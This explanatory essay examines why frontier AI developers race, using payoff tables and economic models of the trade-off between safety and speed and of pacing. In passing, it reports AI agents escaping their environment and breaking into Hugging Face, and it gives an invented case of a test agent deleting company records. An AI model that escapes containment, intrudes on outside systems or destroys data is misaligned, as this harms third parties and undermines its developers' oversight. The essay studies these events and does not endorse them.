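# Why frontier AI developers race: strategy, capability jumps and outside shocks

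## What a race between AI developers is, and two ways to explain it

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. These companies compete for customers, staff, computing power and investors' money, as firms in other industries do. Their competition becomes a race when there is an advantage in getting there before a rival, which gives each company a reason to speed up. Many people inside and outside the industry think this makes developers move faster and take less care than any of them would choose to alone. Others put more weight on events the developers didn't plan, such as a model that turns out far stronger than expected, an accident or a government order.

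As of December 2026 the group is small. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, counts four top companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, White House officials met in early December with six companies that had signed the administration's AI accord: those four, Meta and Nvidia. Nvidia mainly makes chips, so it is more a supplier than a competitor. Meta is more clearly a competitor, since the seven largest training runs with a known estimate all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google, as Our World in Data reports. Anthropic's absence from that list is weak evidence that it trains smaller models, because about half of all notable models have no estimate. Its Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a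 combined score across many tests, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba also compete, but with far less hardware. About 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

Developers make four kinds of choice that need explaining: how fast to train new models, when to release them, how much safety work to do (testing, monitoring, research into control), and when to hold back. A developer can delay a release and still train at full speed. For example, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* recounts that in September 2026, days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revealed that it had a more powerful model still unreleased. Holding back more fully means pacing, or deliberately advancing capability more slowly than possible so that safety work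 can keep up.

### A race as a table of payoffs

The simplest picture of a race comes from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Two developers, A and B, each choose once between holding back and racing, without knowing the other's choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) give the payoffs below in *Against racing to AGI*. They write mainly about states and use the table to set out a view they reject. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

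| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases, and the same is true for B. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 2 each when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

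An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium here. A developer that stops racing alone drops from 2 to 0, and if both show restraint, either one gains a point by racing. This result depends only on how the payoffs rank.

Now add danger. Suppose that whenever at least one developer races, there is one chance in two of a disaster that wipes out both payoffs. The expected payoffs halve in every cell where somebody races:

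| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does better by holding back if B holds back, but still does better by racing if B races. This makes it a coordination game with two equilibria, one in which both race and one in which both hold back. A's best choice depends on what it expects B to do. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B holding back. Holding back is then worth 3*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so A should hold back if *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation gives 3*p* for holding back and 2 + 2*p* for racing, so racing is better for every possible *p*, however much A trusts B.

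If *q* is the chance of disaster, the expected payoff of racing alone is 4(1 − *q*), which falls below 3 once *q* passes one quarter, so the danger need not be as high as one in two. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar table for a different reason. They doubt that the winner of a race could dominate the loser, so they cut the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3, and they set the payoff of joint racing at 1 because of its risks. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice. This is only barely true, because at 3 against 3 a developer certain of its rival's restraint is indifferent, and one with any doubt does better by racing. Restraint is stable only if the payoff of racing alone is clearly below 3.

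What it would take to slow the race depends on which table applies. A prisoner's dilemma requires a change in the payoffs, such as a binding agreement or a penalty, while in a coordination game believable information about the other side's intentions may be enough. Martin writes that the companies see their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. Unless "assurance" means an enforceable deal, that description fits the coordination game better.

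A race may also involve no dilemma. In the laboratory game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both neglect safety earn 2 points each per round, and two who both keep to it earn 1. Game theorists call this a deadlock, because each side wants to race and is content for the other to race too. A dilemma appears only when risk builds up over the whole game. Two players who always play safe can expect 59 points in total, while two who never do can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Mutual safety therefore gives the higher expected score once the risk of disaster exceeds about 13%. Disputes over whether developers are trapped in a race are thus partly about how large the developers think the danger is.

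The models so far assume that the players are equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states of unequal strength and finds that the pull towards racing is strongest when they are nearly level. When one state is well ahead and fears a catastrophe, it may pause while the weaker one races to close the gap. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment. It finds that racing is the only equilibrium when the danger is low, pacing is the only one when the danger is high, and either can be an equilibrium in between.

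### The strategic and the unforeseen account

On the strategic account, developers behave like the players in these tables. A strategic driver is a cause that works through what a developer expects its rivals to do, so the developer would have acted differently if its rivals had been in a different position. The prisoner's dilemma fits this definition even though A races there whatever B chooses, because the payoffs of 4 and 0 exist only when B is close enough for either developer to beat the other. If B were years behind, A could take its time and still arrive first.

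The case for this account begins with how much a developer gains by arriving first. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, put OpenAI's yearly revenue rate at over $40 billion in August 2026. Anthropic's had grown from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026, overtaking OpenAI, which had been much larger. A lead is worth a great deal, then, and can be lost within months. Meanwhile, much of the harm from a serious accident would fall on people outside the company that caused it. Together, these give each developer a reason to spend less on safety than all of them would like. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) made that argument years before the present contest and called for ways to solve the collective action problem between companies. The account would also explain how the heads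 of rival companies can call for a slowdown in the same week and all go on building.

The unforeseen account starts from the fact that developers find out what a model can do largely by training and testing it. An unforeseen driver is a cause the developer had not planned for, and it comes in two forms. A capability jump happens when a model proves much stronger, in general or at one task, than its developer or outsiders expected. A contextual shock is an unplanned event outside the training of models, such as an accident, a government order or a surge in demand. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development. An observer could not have used a payoff table to predict that pause in that month.

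The best argument for this account is that news can explain why behaviour changes on a particular date. Rivalry has been intense for years, and a roughly constant cause cannot explain such a change. A supporter of the strategic account can reply that rivals' positions also change, sometimes quickly, and that constant rivalry still matters because it sets the speed from which developers depart when surprised. Both replies are fair. They suggest that the strategic account may explain the general level of speed and care, while the account based on news may explain sudden departures from it.

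### Two questions to ask of any decision

For any single decision, we can ask whether the developer foresaw the trigger and whether its response depended on where rivals stood. All four combinations of answers are possible, as some invented examples show, so the two accounts are not opposites here either.

A developer learns in January that a rival plans to release a large model in May. It moves its own release from June to April and drops a month of testing. The developer anticipated the release that triggered this change, and it would have kept the month of testing if the rival had been a year behind.

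Another developer opens a data centre in July, on a schedule it set two years earlier, and starts its next training run the same week. The opening triggered the run, but the developer had planned for it and would have used the data centre even without any rivals.

Engineers at a third company find, in a routine test, that a half-trained model can break into well-defended computer systems, which nobody had planned for. The safety team asks for six months to build safeguards. The managers, who believe a rival will soon have a similar model, grant six weeks. They had to make a decision because of the unexpected test result, but they kept the delay short because of the rivalry.

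At a fourth company, a test agent deletes some of the company's records. The company stops every training run until its engineers find the fault. It had not expected the accident, and it would have stopped for just as long whether it was ahead or behind.

A simple contrast between strategy and surprise doesn't fit the six-week delay, because an unforeseen event triggered it but the managers' reasoning was strategic. The answers also come in degrees, since a developer may expect a stronger model but underestimate how strong it will be. Whether a response depended on rivals is hard to establish, because that requires knowing what the developer would have done in a situation that never arose. Outsiders can find only indirect evidence, for example by comparing how developers with close rivals and developers with distant ones react to similar shocks.

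### The shared cause

A third explanation is that a shared cause, such as cheaper computing power or a published training method that everyone can copy, moves all developers at once, without any reaction or surprise. Bogaart and colleagues report that additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, and according to Our World in Data, the computation that goes into notable models has grown roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2010. If better chips reach every developer in the same season, they can all train larger models and finish at about the same time. An outsider might mistake the resulting burst of releases for developers responding to one another.

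This matters for interpreting when developers release their models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) examines release records in which Anthropic usually had the largest revenue and its median frontier release came one week after a rival's. Anthropic may have been responding to its rivals, or all of them may have been following the timing of the same hardware. The sample includes only eight Anthropic releases, so chance could also have contributed to the pattern.

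The shared cause is not always cleanly separate from the race, though. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic's spending on computing has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. A fall in the price of computing power is an outside change that affects every developer, but each developer chooses how much to buy, and it may be buying more because its rival did.

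### What each account predicts

The three explanations part ways on when developers release, how much safety work they do when the race is close, and who pauses alone.

| | Strategic account | Unforeseen account | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release timing | Dates move after news about a rival, even if the developer's own model has not changed | Dates move after the developer's own surprises, with no regular link to news about rivals | Releases bunch when chips or methods improve; if one developer changes its date, the others keep theirs |
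| Safety effort in a close race | Falls as the gap narrows | Rises after accidents and capability jumps, whatever the gap | Rises or falls at all developers together, whatever the gap |
| One-sided pauses | Rare, short or conditional on rivals; mostly by a developer with a comfortable lead | By whichever developer had the surprise, leader or not, until it has dealt with the problem | None; developers slow down together |

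The most useful evidence about release timing is an event that affects only one developer. If one developer falls two months behind for its own reasons and a second then relaxes its schedule, neither shared hardware nor a surprise inside the second company explains the change.

Competition can also increase safety effort, if that effort helps a company win staff or customers. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, calls this a "race to the top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. This is also a strategic driver, because those companies are responding to a rival. Evidence that safety effort rose in a close race would therefore count against the usual form of the strategic account, but not every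 form of it.

The strategic account can explain some one-sided pauses. Roussel and colleagues find that a leader who fears catastrophe may pause while the follower races, and Fudenberg and Koh describe an equilibrium in which a leader far enough above the safe level does the same. A long, unconditional pause by a developer that is level with its rivals or behind them would be harder to explain this way.

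### Why a company's own reasons are weak evidence

A developer's own explanation can support both accounts. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two recent developments as his reasons for a slowdown. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. These reasons support the unforeseen account, but the essay's proposals support the strategic one, because Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own while limits on the rate of progress would need coordination among companies. The invented six-week delay is similar, since a surprise raised the question and the position of rivals influenced the answer.

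But public statements can also serve a company's competitive interests. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for restraint. Critics in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) argue that a slowdown among the largest companies could entrench them just as others try to catch up. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, accuses technology companies of saying one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and cites OpenAI's efforts against mandatory outside audits. None of this proves bad faith, however. Martin notes that AI stocks fell after the calls for restraint, and a company about to go public has every reason to avoid that. The calls are consistent with sincere worry, a wish to lock in a lead, or both, so they provide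 little evidence for choosing between the explanations.

Amodei's concession in the November essay that being ahead "also accelerates the field" deserves more weight than his claim that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, because the concession weakens his company's case and the claim supports it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts only part of that claim. He says that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes does not, and that at other times circumstances force its decisions in ways outsiders cannot easily see. Even an honest executive may not know what the company would have done if its closest rival had been a year behind.

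## Models in which developers trade safety for speed

A mathematical model can compare how a developer acts when its closest rival is near and when that rival is far behind. The payoff tables above are too coarse for this because they offer only racing and holding back, while a real developer decides how much testing to skip. The models below let each developer choose a level of safety or a release date. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which puts numbers on its own model, traces this kind of work to economists' studies of patent races from 1979 onwards. Here each developer sets its plan at the start, whereas Fudenberg and Koh let firms change speed as they go.

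### Safety as the price of speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model that later papers still build on or dispute. The paper first appeared as a technical report of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and was published in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016.

In one model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and only the first one counts. Each team has a capability, *c*, which is how fast it could work, given its talent and money, if it took no precautions. Capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety), and the team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. A team with a capability of 0.8 and a safety level of 0.5 scores 0.3, so a team with a capability of only 0.6 can beat it by choosing a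 safety level below 0.3.

The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's win. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who builds the AI, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. For a company, *e* is mostly how much more it gains from building the AI first than from a rival doing so, rather than hatred of the rival.

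Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All *n* teams then face the same decision. In equilibrium they choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. To find that *s*, consider one team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*.

Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. (The wider the spread of capabilities, the rarer a close finish, so the less a small cut helps.) A win is worth *s* to the team and a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so turning a loss into a win gains *se*. On average the cut therefore brings in *εse*/*μ*. Against this, the team would have won with probability 1/*n* anyway, and in those cases its AI is now less safe by *ε*. That costs *ε*/*n*. The team has no reason to move in either direction when the gain equals the cost, which gives

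*s* = *μ*/(*ne*),

or complete safety whenever the formula gives more than 1.

With *μ* = *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity (*e*) falls to 0.5, two teams are completely safe and five each choose 0.4.

Nobody has measured *μ* or *e* for AI companies, so these percentages are not forecasts. The formula is more useful for showing the direction of each factor's effect. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies the model to a proposed promise by companies to share extreme profits, explains that with a higher *μ* a firm likely gives up a smaller proportion of its score to reach a given level of safety. Skipping tests gains little if talent and hardware decide the race, but it can decide the race if the leading teams are about equally able, because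 *μ* is then in effect small. When *μ* is close to zero, the only equilibrium is to take no precautions.

The result also depends on the assumption that a single winner takes everything. In this model, a team that finishes second makes no sales, learns nothing and poses no danger to anyone.

### Why more information can raise the danger

Armstrong and colleagues then give the teams some information before they choose. In the private case, each team knows only its own capability. A team with capability *x* chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1, so weaker teams take more risk. With two teams and *e* = 1, *s* = *x*/2.

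In the public case, everyone knows everyone's capability, and only the gap *Δ* between the best team and the runner-up matters. To overtake a leader whose safety level is *s*, the runner-up would have to go below *s* − *Δ*, so a win would be worth at most *s* − *Δ* to it. Losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up gives up when winning is worth no more than losing, which happens when *s* is at or below *Δ*/*e*. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of *Δ*/*e*, or complete safety if *Δ* is at least *e*. It still wins, but it takes almost no precautions when the gap is very small.

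The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster at *e* = 1:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *μ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *μ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *μ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Teams with no information are the safest in every row. Such a team bears the added risk of a cut in safety every time it wins, including the races it would have won without cutting. A leader that can see a rival just behind knows that it has to cut safety to win, and by how much. Some leaders also learn that they are far ahead and can be careful, but across all possible races their caution doesn't offset the added risk in close ones.

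Whether private or public knowledge is more dangerous depends on how much capability counts (*μ*) and on the enmity between teams (*e*). At *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1 they are equally dangerous. When capability counts for more, public knowledge is worse, because closely matched teams may take risks even when both are strong, whereas with private knowledge the winner takes risks only if every team is weak. When *μ* and enmity are both low, private knowledge is worse. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the danger is 78% with private knowledge and 67% with public knowledge.

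Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that the ignorant case was close to reality, because research groups knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would lead to it. That case fits 2026 poorly, because companies now run the same tests and outsiders rank the results. Developers still keep some models unreleased, so the real situation is probably between the private and public cases. The public case matches the strategic account most closely, because the leader's care in that case depends only on the size of its lead and the size of the prize.

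### Whether another competitor makes things worse

In *s* = *μ*/(*ne*), doubling the number of teams, *n*, halves safety, *s*. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, which is less likely with more rivals, so the cut does it less expected harm.

More teams also raise the danger in the public case. With private knowledge, they can lower it if capability matters enough, because extra teams make it more likely that at least one is strong, and strong teams are careful. At *e* = 0.5, five teams become safer than two once *μ* passes about 3.8. The danger is then roughly 5% with two teams or five, so this exception matters little in practice.

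Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches the opposite conclusion, that two competitors are the worst case and adding more reduces recklessness. In the model, each player chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. The technology causes a catastrophe for everyone if it passes a threshold that nobody knows. The threshold is the same for all players, so the least restrained one alone determines the risk. If no catastrophe happens, looser restrictions give a player a better chance of winning.

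As a result, all players end up as reckless as the one who most wants to win, even if some of them care much less about winning. The boldest player sets the risk for everyone, so a player who is more careful than the rest gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer.

The outcome depends most on how decisive a small advantage is, which Polborn measures with an exponent, *α*. A player 10% less restrained than its only rival wins 57% of the time if *α* is 3 and 95% of the time if *α* is 30. Suppose a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good, and risk rises linearly as restrictions loosen. Then even the safest equilibrium between two players carries a 6.7% chance of catastrophe at *α* = 3 and a 42% chance at *α* = 30. With five players, these figures fall to 4.5% and 32%. Complete recklessness is also always an equilibrium, but Polborn follows earlier work in treating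 the safest one as the natural outcome.

The two models disagree about numbers because they disagree about who gets hurt. In *Racing to the Precipice* a team's own carelessness harms it only if it wins, which is less likely in a crowd. For Polborn, a player that pushes past the threshold dies whether or not it would have won, and the number of others who die with it doesn't change its loss. The benefit of pushing, meanwhile, falls as the field grows, since a slight edge over one rival is worth more than a slight edge over nine. (This holds as long as the prize is no larger than the loss from a catastrophe.)

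The break-in at Hugging Face is closer to Polborn's model in one way, since OpenAI's agents did the damage without OpenAI having won anything. But the shared threshold is a strong assumption, because it implies that five equally careless developers are no more dangerous than one. If each instead had an independent 4.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of the five would cause one would be about 20%. Accidents inside companies look more like independent risks than like a shared threshold, which weakens the case that extra competitors are harmless.

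### A fixed pool of resources

Polborn also co-wrote a newer model that supports the opposite conclusion. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that could do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. Each firm splits its limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises its chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety delays arrival but lowers the risk of "doom", their word for an existential catastrophe.

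In this model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry as a whole moves resources from safety to speed. AGI then comes sooner and is more likely to end in doom. The logic of *Racing to the Precipice* probably explains much of this. A firm's safety work is useful when that firm wins, which seldom happens in a crowded field, while its spending on speed reduces every rival's chance of winning.

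The model also has a critical market size, above which firms keep racing even though the expected value of AGI is negative. In smaller markets, reaching AGI has a positive expected payoff for them. In an account by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe hits a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

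Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, doom is a loss of 100 for every firm, and the chance of doom is 60%. Building AGI is then worth 40 − 60, or −20, to the winner, so a firm with no rivals wouldn't build it. But a firm whose rival is going to build it anyway gets −60 by staying out. If it races and has an even chance of winning, it gets −20 half of the time and −60 the other half, which averages −40. Racing is therefore the better choice, even though both firms would be better off at zero if neither built AGI. The example leaves out timing, which is part of the full model, and assumes that the rival won't stop.

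*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a similar zone from a different kind of model, which treats the choice of when to invest as an option. In this zone, which the paper calls the "suicide region", firms invest and deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by doing so.

This is a stronger claim than the one behind the coordination game, where trust was enough for both developers to hold back. Trust helps less above the critical size, unless something makes it binding. According to UChicago Harris, a firm that can convincingly commit to going slower and spending more on safety should lead its competitors to slow down too, and all of them can gain. A press release is unlikely to make such a commitment convincing. Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may support industry-wide rules because common limits relieve the pressure on each of them.

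Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI nearer. If the number of firms is above the critical size, it also increases doom risk. Below that size, extra resources can reduce the risk by leaving room for safety work alongside capability work. A government that restricts chips could thus make a concentrated industry more dangerous. Dziuda suggests that limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain might work better, and also sees merit in a publicly supported project that puts safety before speed.

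The claim that new competitors spread resources more thinly assumes that the total is fixed. This is reasonable over a single year, since chip factories can make only so many chips and one company's order leaves fewer for the others. It is a poor assumption over a decade, because a new competitor can attract new investors and prompt the construction of new power stations, which increases the total.

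### Releasing too early, or waiting for someone else to try

In the models so far, the only mistake companies can make is to move too fast. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can also make companies too slow, at least from their own point of view.

In the model, two firms each have a new AI technology and two periods in which to release it. The technology has some probability of being unsafe. A safe product earns a profit, set at 1 per period when only one firm is selling. An unsafe product causes a harmful event, and the firm pays part of the damage. Releasing early shows for certain whether the product is safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before the second period. A firm that waits runs a private test instead, which a safe product always passes and an unsafe one may also pass.

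Two further features create the competition. First, if only one firm releases early and its product is safe, that firm keeps more than half of the market after the other arrives. Choi and colleagues justify this on the grounds that user data improves a model, customers find it hard to switch and AI helps write its own successor. Second, because developers build their systems in similar ways, one firm's product may be more likely to be unsafe if the other's is.

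If an early release loses money on average in the period when it happens, and tests are perfect, two firms acting as one would always wait, because they would learn as much from a free test as from a release. If the firms compete, whether they wait depends on the early mover's advantage. In one example, a product has a 55% chance of being unsafe, the penalty equals one period's profit, both periods count equally, and the risks are moderately correlated (0.5). Releasing early alone then loses an average of 0.10 of one period's profit.

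- If an early mover keeps 90% of the later market, going early gains 0.13. Both firms release early whatever they expect of each other, which Choi and colleagues call a race to the bottom.
- If it keeps 70%, the gain is about 0.07. A firm that expects its rival to wait will wait. But if the rival releases early, the two share the market and therefore the loss, so joining in costs only 0.05 and is worth doing. There are two equilibria, as in the coordination game, and the authors put the bad one down to fear of missing out.
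- If it keeps 60%, the gain is about 0.03 and both wait.

The race is worse when the firms' risks are related. An early mover's advantage is worth something only if both products turn out safe, because otherwise the firm has either no rival to hold off or no product to sell. The more alike the technologies are, the more often both are safe. If the risks in the example were unrelated, the gain at a 90% share would drop from 0.13 to 0.08, and the firms would no longer release early regardless of each other.

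Now let the two technologies carry exactly the same risk and let the tests be imperfect. One firm's release then tells the other all it needs to know. Suppose the chance of an unsafe product is 59%, tests catch 80% of unsafe products, an early mover keeps 60% of the later market, and the penalty and the weighting are as before. The model's formulas give these expected profits, in hundredths of one period's full profit, with A's first:

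| | B waits | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 9.9, 9.9 | 16.4, 6.6 |
| A releases early | 6.6, 16.4 | 11.5, 11.5 |

Each firm does better by waiting, whatever the other does. If B waits, A gets 9.9 by waiting and 6.6 by releasing. If B releases, A gets 16.4 by waiting and 11.5 by releasing. So both wait and get 9.9 each, although they would get 11.5 each if both released early. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the selfish choice is to wait and let the other firm find out whether the product is dangerous. Firms usually delay in order to free-ride on a rival's trial in this way. When the risks are unrelated and early movers gain little, a firm may also wait in the hope that its rival will fail and leave it the whole market.

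"Too little" and "too early" here are relative to the two firms' combined profits, not the public interest. The firm doesn't pay for all the damage or collect all the benefits to consumers. For a single firm, private and public interests coincide only if the penalty equals the total damage divided by one plus the consumers' benefit, with all three measured relative to the firm's profit. If consumers gain as much as the firm does, the firm should pay half of the damage. When the possible damage to society is large, it is usually best for the public if neither firm releases early. The waiting in the table might then be what the public wants, even though it disappoints both firms' shareholders.

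The size of the early mover's advantage is also uncertain. How quickly Anthropic's revenue overtook OpenAI's is evidence against an advantage of 90%. The assumption that withdrawing a system ends the harm is more doubtful. A company can take down a chatbot that gives bad advice, but it can't necessarily recall a system that has copied itself elsewhere. If withdrawal doesn't end the harm, an early release loses its value as a trial.

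Danger has a different effect here than in the model with a critical market size. With equal weights and a penalty equal to the profit, Choi and colleagues find that as the chance of an unsafe product rises, there is first a race to the bottom, then too little early release, and above about 73% no early release, whether the firms compete or cooperate. High risk slows the race because a firm that stays out avoids the penalty. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, staying out doesn't protect a firm from the harm, so firms can race at full speed even when the risk is terrible. The effect of danger therefore depends largely on what sort of harm a developer has in mind. A developer that fears lawsuits and lost customers should slow down when its own product looks dangerous, but it has much less reason to if it fears a catastrophe that a rival would cause anyway.

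### Plans made before the news arrives

Developers in these models can't change their minds in response to something they hadn't allowed for. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams may learn their capabilities before they choose a level of safety, but they can't revise that choice afterwards. Armstrong and colleagues describe teams gradually lowering their safety in response to one another as a way they might reach the equilibrium, but don't model the steps.

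The model by Choi and colleagues comes closest to letting firms respond to news. A firm that waits sees its own test result and, if its rival released early, whether the rival's product was safe. It then decides whether to enter the market. When the products' risks are closely related and tests are poor, a rival's failure is enough to keep the waiting firm out, even if its own test found no problem. But the firm knew from the start what news could arrive and how likely each possibility was, so it could have planned its response in advance.

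OpenAI's pause after its agents broke into Hugging Face would fit these models only if the company had already listed such an event as a possibility and decided how to respond. The models also exclude capability jumps, since no developer in them discovers partway through that a system is much stronger than any outcome it considered at the start. They can show that rivalry is enough to produce haste and carelessness, but because they leave out surprises, they can't show that surprises matter less than rivalry.

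## Models in which developers can speed up, pause and respond

Real developers watch each other and change course during a race. A company that slows down can speed up again if its rivals don't follow, and rivals may respond to a company that speeds up sharply by doing the same. Fudenberg and Koh model these responses in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* to find out when firms that care only about profit would slow to a safe pace without a government making them.

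### Speed, safety and profit

Two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds, so a year of racing adds one year's worth of progress and a pause leaves capability unchanged. Development has no direct cost.

Meanwhile, a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate, *g*, between 0 and 1. The threshold represents the level of capability that alignment research and public institutions can currently cope with. If *g* is one half, the threshold rises half as fast as a racing firm advances. Neither firm can change *g*.

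The hazard, which is the chance per unit of time of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet, depends only on the leading firm's capability. It is zero until the leader passes the threshold. It can jump at that point, and it then stays level or rises as the leader advances further. A catastrophe permanently ends both firms' profits, and the firms take no other harm from it into account.

A pause doesn't remove this danger at once, because a leader above the threshold remains exposed until safety catches up. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) calls this state hazard, the danger of having a model of a given capability in the world, and distinguishes it from step hazard, the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Step hazard ends as soon as training stops. Fudenberg and Koh's model includes only state hazard, so it probably understates the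 value of a pause if much of the danger comes from training.

A firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns profit at the rate exp(*αA* − *βB*). Its own progress raises its profit at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate *β*. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms' profits grow when they advance together. The firms discount future profit at rate *r*.

In one of the paper's numerical examples, *α* is 2, *β* is 1, *r* is 3 and *g* is one half. If one unit of time is ten years, racing raises a firm's profit by 20% a year, a racing rival lowers it by 10% a year, and the firm discounts the future at 30% a year. None of these numbers is an estimate for a real company.

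### What racing and pacing are worth

Suppose the two firms are level and exactly at the safety threshold, and the hazard above it is a constant, *λ*. If both race forever, their profits grow at rate *α* − *β*, and the hazard works like extra discounting. Each firm's expected total profit, as a multiple of its current yearly profit, is

1/(*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*).

If both pace, moving at speed *g* along the threshold, profits grow more slowly but there is no danger. Each firm then gets

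1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)).

Racing is worth less than pacing when the hazard *λ* exceeds (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the growth in profit that the firms give up by pacing. This threshold is 5% a year in the example. Pacing is worth 4 years of current profit, while racing is worth 4.35 years if the hazard is 3% a year and 3.45 years if it is 9%.

At a 3% annual risk of catastrophe, the firms prefer to race together, even though ten years of racing carries a 26% chance of catastrophe. Their preference is no guide to what the public should want, because they discount the future heavily and ignore everyone else's losses.

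The inequality compares two joint outcomes. It doesn't show that either firm would keep to the better one. Suppose the hazard is 9% a year and each firm has to choose once, at the start, between pacing forever and racing forever. The profit formula gives these payoffs, in years of current profit, with A's first:

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 4.00, 4.00 | 2.56, 4.17 |
| A races | 4.17, 2.56 | 3.45, 3.45 |

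This is again a prisoner's dilemma: both firms race and get 3.45, when they could have had 4.

If B can respond, A is no longer tempted to speed up. A gets 4.17 only if B keeps pacing forever while A pulls away. If B sees A speed up and immediately races too, A gets 3.45, which is less than the 4 it had. Fudenberg and Koh prove that permanent joint pacing can be an equilibrium whenever it pays at least as much as joint racing. So (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) is also the hazard at which pacing becomes possible, although racing remains an equilibrium at hazards well above it.

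Firms can also sustain pacing under a much wider class of profit functions than the exponential, as long as the hazard never rises too high. They can do so with a simple threat that if either departs from the plan, both will race forever. However, a long enough delay in seeing each other's progress can make pacing impossible to sustain.

### When racing, pacing or both can last

The hazard in the full model can grow with distance from the threshold. The effective hazard summarizes it as a single number, the constant hazard that would make joint racing from the threshold worth the same as under the actual hazard. In the example, if racing is worth 3.45 years of profit, the effective hazard is 9% a year, whether the actual hazard is constant or starts near zero and climbs.

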